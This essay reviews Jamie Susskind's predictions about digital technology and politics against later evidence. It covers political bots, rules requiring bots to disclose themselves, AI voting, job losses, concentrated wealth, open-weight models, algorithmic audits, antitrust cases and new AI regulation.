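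An essay on the site Tiny Subversions called the mood after 2016 a "bot scare". It noted that The Washington Post had first suggested in a headline that bots were involved in the Virginia governor's race, then changed the headline to a question.

Susskind treated the bot counts as evidence of an "appreciable impact", but even correct counts would measure only how much bots posted. By his own account, most political bots of the time could only repeat slogans. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) studied Russia's 2016 influence campaign on Twitter, which used accounts run by people, and found no meaningful link between seeing its posts and changes in attitudes or voting. Susskind's figures were thus poor support for a prediction that turned out to be partly right. The machines that now win arguments can respond to what people say, which the bots of 2016 could not do.

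His other example was Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz. Susskind told the Carnegie Council that the firm had targeted voters with messages that its algorithms predicted they would like. America's Federal Trade Commission found in 2019 that the firm had deceived users to collect the data. Britain's Information Commissioner reported in 2020 that the firm's methods mostly relied on widely available techniques, and that its own staff had doubted the accuracy of some of its predictions. She found no significant involvement by the firm in the Brexit referendum.

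The misuse of data was therefore real, but the firm's power over voters was largely a claim it made to sell its services. Later experiments also cast doubt on such claims. Simon reports that in a study of more than 42,000 people in Britain, tailoring an AI's arguments to each person did little, while including more facts made the arguments more persuasive.

The Cambridge Analytica scandal can't confirm Susskind's foresight, although a reviewer who returned to the book in 2026 counted it among the scandals that do. The story broke in March 2018, about six months before the book came out, and Susskind was already citing it as a past event in September.

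### Making bots identify themselves

In the New York Times article, Susskind proposed that owners should have to register their chatbots publicly, and that each bot should always disclose that it is a bot and say who owns and controls it. He also suggested that platforms limit how often a bot may post, and use "moderator-bots" to demand sources from bots that spread suspect information. He pointed to a bill by Senator Dianne Feinstein, which Congress never passed, that would have required platforms to make users disclose bots and barred candidates from using bots that pose as people.

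The rules now in force are narrower than his proposal. Since July 2019, California has forbidden anyone to use a bot to mislead a person about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious. Neither law creates a public register or requires a chatbot to name its owner. A separate European regulation has required political advertisements to name their sponsor since October 2025.

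Experiments suggest that the missing part matters most. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* that such labels made no difference to more than 1,500 Americans, although most of them believed the labels. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) compared a plain label with a card that told people the chatbot meant to persuade them and showed them its instructions. The label, which is closer to what the laws mostly require, did little, but the card reduced persuasion on all 60 policy issues, by an estimated 2 points or more on each. Requiring a bot to name its owner, as Susskind wanted, might put people on guard in a similar way.

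### Five kinds of democracy

Debate is only half of democracy as Susskind describes it, since citizens must also decide. He sets out five models for the future:

- In deliberative democracy, people discuss a problem until they find a solution that all or most reasonable people can accept.
- In direct democracy, they vote on policies themselves, perhaps several times a day by phone.
- In wiki democracy, they write and edit the laws together online.
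- In data democracy, the government learns what people want from the data they produce, such as their travel, purchases and searches, and relies less on votes.
- In AI democracy, AI systems take some political decisions or vote on citizens' behalf.

Liquid democracy is a variant of direct democracy in which citizens may lend their vote on a subject to somebody they trust. In the Carnegie Council interview, Susskind gave the example of a vote on the local hospital.

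Suppose a town of 10,000 adults must decide whether to close its emergency department and send patients to a larger hospital 15 miles away. In a direct vote by phone, 3,000 people take part, and the department stays open by 1,800 votes to 1,200. If 2,000 of the people who didn't vote had instead lent their votes to a group of doctors and nurses who believe the larger hospital would save more lives, the department would close by 3,200 votes to 1,800. The doctors know more about survival rates than their neighbours do, but not necessarily about how to weigh those rates against a long journey for people without cars. Some may also have their own jobs to think about.

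Delegation can also give a few people many votes. Germany's Pirate Party used a liquid system for its internal debates, and a 2015 study by Christoph Kling and colleagues found that a few "super-voters" had collected many delegations. These members mostly voted with the majority, so they rarely used their power to overturn a result.

With AI voting, a system casts a ballot for each of the 10,000 adults. It might vote to keep the department on behalf of a woman who has no car and often visits the hospital, and to close it on behalf of a healthy man who drives past the larger one every day. He might have voted to keep it for his neighbours' sake, but his travel data would not show that.

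### The case for AI voting and Mill's objection

Susskind takes the idea of AI voting from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who imagined systems that vote thousands of times a day for each citizen. The argument is that a system with information about people's actual lives and values could represent them better than an election held every few years, in which only some citizens vote and the options are few. AI in politics also has some popular appeal. Lechterman's *The Perfect Politician* cites a 2021 survey in which 51 percent of Europeans, but only 31 percent of people in Britain, supported replacing at least some politicians with AI.

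Lechterman doubts that data reveal what people want. Late-night scrolling and impulse buying may reflect habits that people would like to break. He also objects that data democracy leaves out discussion, through which people test their preferences and sometimes change them.

As the review in E-International Relations notes, Susskind himself raises an objection that draws on John Stuart Mill, who argued in the nineteenth century that taking part in politics develops people's abilities. A citizen with a public duty has to weigh interests other than his own, and gets better at it with practice. If a machine weighs those interests for him, he loses that practice even when the machine gets the answer right.

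Mill's objection is weaker against a system that handles thousands of minor questions nobody would otherwise have considered. Voting every few years does not teach people much either, and Mill highly valued jury service and local office, which demand more. The objection is strongest where AI would replace an argument that people would have had, as they might about the hospital. It would mostly not apply to an AI that explained the choices and left the vote to the citizen.

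### What people have tried since

The most promising trials use AI to help people deliberate. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a system, the Habermas Machine, in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Members of small British groups each wrote their opinion on a political question. The AI drafted statements that the whole group might accept, the members ranked and criticised them, and the AI revised the top-ranked one. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The system is close to the public-spirited bot that Susskind hoped for, and people still judge the statements, but whoever runs it has some power over the wording.

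Bots that vote for citizens remain experimental. César Hidalgo wants to give every citizen a personal bot that negotiates laws. In 2024, Jairo Gudiño, Hidalgo and colleagues trained language models on Brazilians' policy preferences. The models predicted a person's other choices better than assuming that people agree with everything their preferred candidate proposes, but this is a weak test for a bot that would cast a person's vote.

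AI candidates have done badly. In Britain's 2024 election, a businessman stood in Brighton as "AI Steve", promising to follow policies that voters had shaped through a chatbot, and won 179 votes. That year a man in Cheyenne, Wyoming, ran for mayor on a promise to let a chatbot make the decisions, and lost the primary.

Albania went further in September 2025, when its prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella as a minister and said it would make public contracts free of corruption. The presidential decree made Rama responsible for Diella. That December, the authorities put the head of the state agency that had developed Diella under house arrest in an investigation into rigged tenders. The case fits Susskind's remark that every system has a human designer, owner or controller behind it.

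### The dispute of November 2026

The people who build the most powerful AI systems have since disagreed about how much decision-making to hand over to AI. Axios reported on 25 November 2026, in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman of OpenAI both spoke in favor of keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic.

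Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (November 2026). He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

Amodei's distinction is clear for a car but less clear for much of what governments do. Allocating hospital beds and deciding who qualifies for a benefit are both tasks, but they also involve judgments about who deserves what, as do the credit and insurance decisions that algorithms already help make. A country could therefore hand over much of its government to AI one task at a time, without ever voting on whether AI should govern.

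## Jobs, wealth and limits on those who own the technology

Employers can also hand work to capable systems one task at a time. According to Coughlin's review of *Future Politics*, Susskind predicts that this will eliminate jobs "almost en masse" and that telling people to retrain will make less and less sense. Paid work may then stop being the basis of income, status and meaning. He also expects a few owners to accumulate the data, algorithms and machines that produce wealth, until people start to question their property rights.

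### Have the jobs gone?

American figures give little support to the first step. HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026) reported unemployment of 4.0 percent for November 2026, which is low by historical standards. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) reported that Goldman Sachs had counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the around 1.7 million people American employers typically lay off or dismiss each month.

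The count could be too high or too low. A company may blame AI because that sounds better to investors than weak sales, or it may keep quiet about AI to avoid controversy. The count also leaves out jobs that employers never advertised because software now does the work. Hiring stalled in November, which could happen if AI were preventing new jobs without eliminating existing ones, but hiring stalls for many other reasons. Goldman thinks AI is holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry. It also estimates that construction employment tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend, though many of those jobs will end when the buildings are finished.

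Call centres should show the effect early, since chatbots do much the same work. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, found in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that employment was 5.3 percent below its peak of December 2023. In the middle-income countries it studied, half of the workers who moved on found other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay. But the Philippine industry association says its contact-centre and business-process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to The Straits Times (November 2026) in *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?*

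So far, this looks more like a slow decline in one occupation than mass unemployment. It also gives little support to Rogan's hope that AI would take over drudgery and leave people with more interesting work. His examples came from the professions, such as young lawyers who no longer have to sort thousands of emails by hand. A call-centre worker who moves to a worse-paid sales job has not gained more interesting work.

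There is also little sign that work has lost its place as the basis of income and status. A universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, could replace lost wages, but Susskind recognises that work provides more than money. Rogan reports that Susskind wants political theorists, economists and psychologists to help some other activity replace work as the one society esteems most. With unemployment at 4 percent, nobody has yet needed to test whether this is possible.

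### The wealth cyclone

In Susskind's "wealth cyclone", the owners of productive technology gain wealth and use it to acquire more of the technology. People without capital have traditionally been able to work, save and buy some. Rogan explains that in Susskind's future the unemployed could invest only what they saved from state payments. Susskind combines this idea with the economist Thomas Piketty's argument that the return on capital tends to exceed the rate of economic growth.

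Suppose an investor owns $10 million of delivery robots that return 5 percent a year after all costs, while wages grow by 1.5 percent a year. If she reinvests everything, her fleet will be worth about $43 million in 30 years, while a salary of $50,000 will have grown to about $78,000. But if she spends more than 70 percent of her return each year, her fortune will grow more slowly than wages. The wealth cyclone therefore depends on owners saving enough and on returns staying high. Lasting returns are uncertain for AI models, because a better one can make an expensive model obsolete within months.

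The best evidence for Susskind's "wealth cyclone" is the shrinking share of American income that goes to workers. Employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, December 2026). That put 2026 on course to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which workers received less than half.

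This supports Susskind's claim that workers will get a smaller share, but it doesn't show that AI is the cause. Labour's share had been falling for decades before chatbots. The income that doesn't go to employees also includes rent, taxes on production and the earnings of the self-employed, so what employees lost didn't necessarily go to the owners of AI. The figures do suggest that he put the steps in the wrong order, or at least that capital's share can rise while nearly everyone who wants a job still has one.

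Susskind's last economic step, in which people question property itself, has hardly begun. Coughlin notes that the concentrated wealth of America's Gilded Age led to antitrust law, and that the digital lifeworld may similarly challenge the strong protection of intellectual property. In the best-known disputes so far, people have tried to enforce their property rights rather than question property itself. Authors sued Anthropic over its use of their books, and in 2025 a judge ruled that training a model on books could be lawful but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion.

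Susskind doesn't think paying people for their data is the answer. In Bristol Ideas' *Jamie Susskind In conversation with Andrew Kelly* (2022), he called that "completely the wrong diagnosis", because one person's data is worth little and people get useful free services in return. He thinks the serious harm is to privacy, liberty and democracy, and that a small payment would not repair it.

### Models that anyone can download

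The strongest evidence against concentrated ownership is that several companies give away capable models. They publish the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with suitable computers can run or modify a copy.

In an extract from the book, published by Truthout as *For Tech Firms, Power Lies in the Coding*, Susskind argues that power belongs to those who control a technology, who are not necessarily its owners. A woman may own her phone and smart thermostat, but the manufacturer controls the code and can change it without asking her. Downloadable AI models reverse this, because the developer may still hold the copyright but can't alter or switch off the copy on somebody else's computer.

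These models are also good enough to compete. Amazon released one called Ergo on 1 December 2026. *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (The Rundown AI, December 2026) reports that Ergo passed 65 percent of tasks on Amazon's own coding test and cost a tenth as much as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85 percent. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two coding tests. American companies already use Chinese models widely enough to alarm the two House chairmen.

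But a company that downloads a very large model still needs computers to run it, and will often rent them from a cloud provider. Amazon is the biggest of these, so it can give away a model and still profit from its use. The few companies that can afford to train such models may also stop publishing them. The strongest models are not available at all. Axios (November 2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones.

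Downloadable models therefore weaken the prediction as it applies to models, but they do much less to change who owns chips, personal data and the services people already use. They also make accidents harder to contain, since nobody can recall a dangerous model once thousands of people have copied it.

### Freedom from other people's goodwill

Susskind's answer to concentrated power is digital republicanism, which holds that people are not free while the firms and officials who run digital systems can treat them however they like. This idea of freedom goes back to ancient Rome, and Susskind takes its modern form from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who defines freedom as the absence of domination.

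Someone can be dominated even when nobody interferes with them. A driver might get all her work through an app whose owner can suspend her account without giving a reason, but has never done so. On the usual liberal view she is free, since nobody has interfered with her. Republicans would disagree, because her livelihood depends on the owner's goodwill and she will probably hesitate to criticise the company. Susskind told Democracy Paradox that republicans wanted to abolish kingship rather than have nicer kings. Similarly, he objects to "the idea of a Zuckerberg or Musk" more than to either man.

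Facebook let users vote on its rules only for as long as it chose to. Susskind recalls in *Digital Technology Demands A New Political Philosophy* that at least 667,000 people voted on a new set of policies in 2012, and 88 percent were against. Facebook adopted the policies anyway, because it had made the result binding only if 30 percent of all users took part, which would have required more than 300 million votes. It later stopped holding votes.

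The theory requires rules that the powerful cannot waive, and some way for the people affected to challenge them. People could not escape power altogether in the digital lifeworld, and the theory doesn't require them to.

### Inspecting the algorithm

An algorithmic audit is one such check. Susskind described it to the Carnegie Council as a compromise between secrecy and full publication, in which a trusted third party inspects the system and certifies that it meets some standard, as an accountant does with a company's books.

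Varghese asks how anyone can make an algorithm transparent when it is too complex for people to understand. In later interviews, Susskind partly answers this by proposing to test what the system does. If hiring software shortlists 200 of 1,000 white applicants but only 120 of 1,000 equally qualified Black applicants, an auditor can see that something is wrong without knowing which calculation caused it. Susskind would also shift the burden of proof. After a credible allegation of discrimination, the company would have to show that its system obeys the law, and could not claim as a defense that the system is too opaque to explain.

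New York City has tried compulsory audits, with poor results. Since July 2023, employers there that use certain automated hiring software have had to publish a yearly bias audit. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for their paper *Null Compliance* (2024) and found that only 18 had posted one. The law may not have applied to some of the others, but it gives employers so much discretion to decide whether it covers them that outsiders can't tell.

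### Dividing up the powers

The book's more radical proposal is a new separation of powers. Susskind would separate force, scrutiny and perception-control, much as traditional constitutions separate legislatures, governments and courts. As usually reported, his rule is that no firm may monopolise any one of these powers or hold significant control over more than one.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, is a good test case for limits on those who own the technology. It exercises force through its Waymo cars, because passengers can't make them break the speed limit. It controls much of what people see through Google Search and YouTube, and it collects data about its users through those services and Android phones.

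Alphabet probably passes the first part of the rule. Google handled almost 90 percent of American search queries in 2020, but people also get information from television, newspapers, social media and rival chatbots, so Google has no monopoly on how people perceive the world. Waymo drives a tiny share of all miles. But Alphabet clearly fails the second part and would have to give up some of these businesses.

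Selling Waymo would be fairly simple, but Search is harder to split up because it uses data about people to decide what to show them. Scrutiny and perception-control are parts of the same product, as they are in any personalised feed. Taken literally, the rule would forbid any large firm from offering such products. A workable version would have to define "significant" and either separate whole businesses or restrict how data moves between them.

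American courts have instead considered whether Google illegally monopolised markets. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that it had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, partly by paying Apple and others to make it the default. In September 2025 he declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but he banned exclusive deals and ordered it to share some search data with competitors. Google appealed in January 2026, and the Justice Department filed its own appeal the following month. In a separate case, Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled in April 2025 that Google had illegally monopolised two markets in advertising technology. The government asked her to order the sale of Google's advertising exchange, and she heard closing arguments that November. Google also lost a case that the games company Epic brought over Android's app store, and an appeals court upheld the verdict in July 2025.

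None of these cases addressed whether the same company should own a search engine and a fleet of driverless cars. This supports Susskind's complaint, quoted in Hendrickson's review of *Future Politics*, that antitrust is "structured by reference to markets, not forms of power". Rogan thinks old-fashioned competition policy might be enough if governments had the resolve to use it. The search ruling partly supports him, because sharing data with rivals weakens Google's control over it. But sharing also gives more companies information about people's searches, so a remedy for monopoly can increase the scrutiny people are under.

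### A fuller set of remedies

Varghese calls transparency and the separation of powers "powerful slogans" that lack detail, and doubts that national institutions could enforce them against multinational companies. The journalist Rafael Behr also found the remedies thin. The criticism is fair, although Susskind had said he was not offering specific regulatory proposals.

Susskind proposed many limits on technology companies in *The Digital Republic* (2022). The book argues against "market individualism", the belief that consumer choice and competition will keep these companies in order. Under this approach, people are supposed to protect themselves by agreeing to terms and conditions, which hardly anyone reads and nobody can negotiate. Susskind calls this the consent trap. He would give senior people in the industry professional duties like those of doctors and lawyers, and require important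 products to pass tests before sale. New regulators would inspect companies, people could appeal against important algorithmic decisions, and antitrust authorities could consider media diversity as well as prices. Panels of ordinary citizens, chosen somewhat like juries, would advise on questions such as whether two technology companies should merge.

Susskind prefers national rules to a world regulator. He told Bristol Ideas that France and the United States have different traditions of free speech, and that a platform should respect the values of the people it affects. National rules partly answer Varghese's point about borders, because a big enough market can set terms for foreign companies. Susskind's example was California, whose emissions standards changed the cars that German manufacturers made.

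The Irish Times said Irish politicians should read the book before going further with their own digital laws. Cohen, in *Bringing the Internet under control*, liked the audits and the testing before sale, which he compared to the approval of new medicines. He was sceptical about the citizen panels and wondered how his fellow subway passengers would handle the taxation of data processing. Voters later approved the kind of change that Ireland's citizens' assembly on abortion had recommended, which is some evidence against him, though abortion is mainly a moral question rather than a technical one like data taxation.

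Joshua Huminski argued in Diplomatic Courier that Susskind ignores politics, which may be the biggest obstacle to any of this. The sociologist Su-ming Khoo was harsher in a review of *The Digital Republic*, calling the solutions familiar and Susskind "oddly ambivalent" about state intervention. Khoo also objected that elites have often used republican ideals to disguise their own rule, and preferred the digital commons that civic groups have built since the 1980s.

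### What the new laws check

Legislators have since adopted versions of some of these ideas. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026).

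American states have concentrated on the developers of the most capable models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act will apply from January 2027 to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and will give them 72 hours to report an incident, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, which is at most 0.2 percent of such a company's annual revenue. Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026).

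These laws show that Huminski was too pessimistic about legislation, at least outside Washington, but they are mostly meant to prevent accidents and catastrophes. A company could publish an honest safety framework, pass every audit and never have a serious incident, and still cut off a customer without explanation or quietly change which news its chatbot mentions. Susskind's driver would be no freer under such a company. The whistleblower protections do more for her, because they help insiders expose abuses, and Europe's power to keep a model off the market lets a public authority overrule an owner.

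Two older European laws come closer to what Susskind wants. Since 2018, data protection law has let people contest certain decisions that machines make about them without human involvement. Since March 2024, the Digital Markets Act has barred Alphabet and other very large platforms from combining personal data from their different services without the user's consent. This is a modest separation of powers, since it limits the data one part of Alphabet can get from another. Unfortunately, the limit depends on consent, so it runs into Susskind's trap again.

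### The danger of a stronger state

Every law that restrains companies gives some power to the government that enforces it. Susskind told the Carnegie Council that state control of powerful technologies has risks, as does control by private companies. *The Digital Republic* therefore includes a "parsimony principle", under which the state should get no more power than it needs.

The book extract in Truthout describes how governments already use private systems to get data, by asking for it, buying it from brokers, passing laws to obtain it or hacking the companies that hold it. Google received more than 10,000 government requests for information in 2011 and complied with 93 percent of them. Breaking up a company would not necessarily prevent this, because a government could collect the same data from several smaller firms.

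Companies sometimes refuse government demands, as Apple did in 2016 when the FBI wanted it to unlock a dead terrorist's iPhone. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the American military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the government ordered federal agencies to stop using the models. A republican would want protection from surveillance written into a law that binds both the company and the government, rather than left to the conscience of a chief executive, who may change his mind or be replaced.
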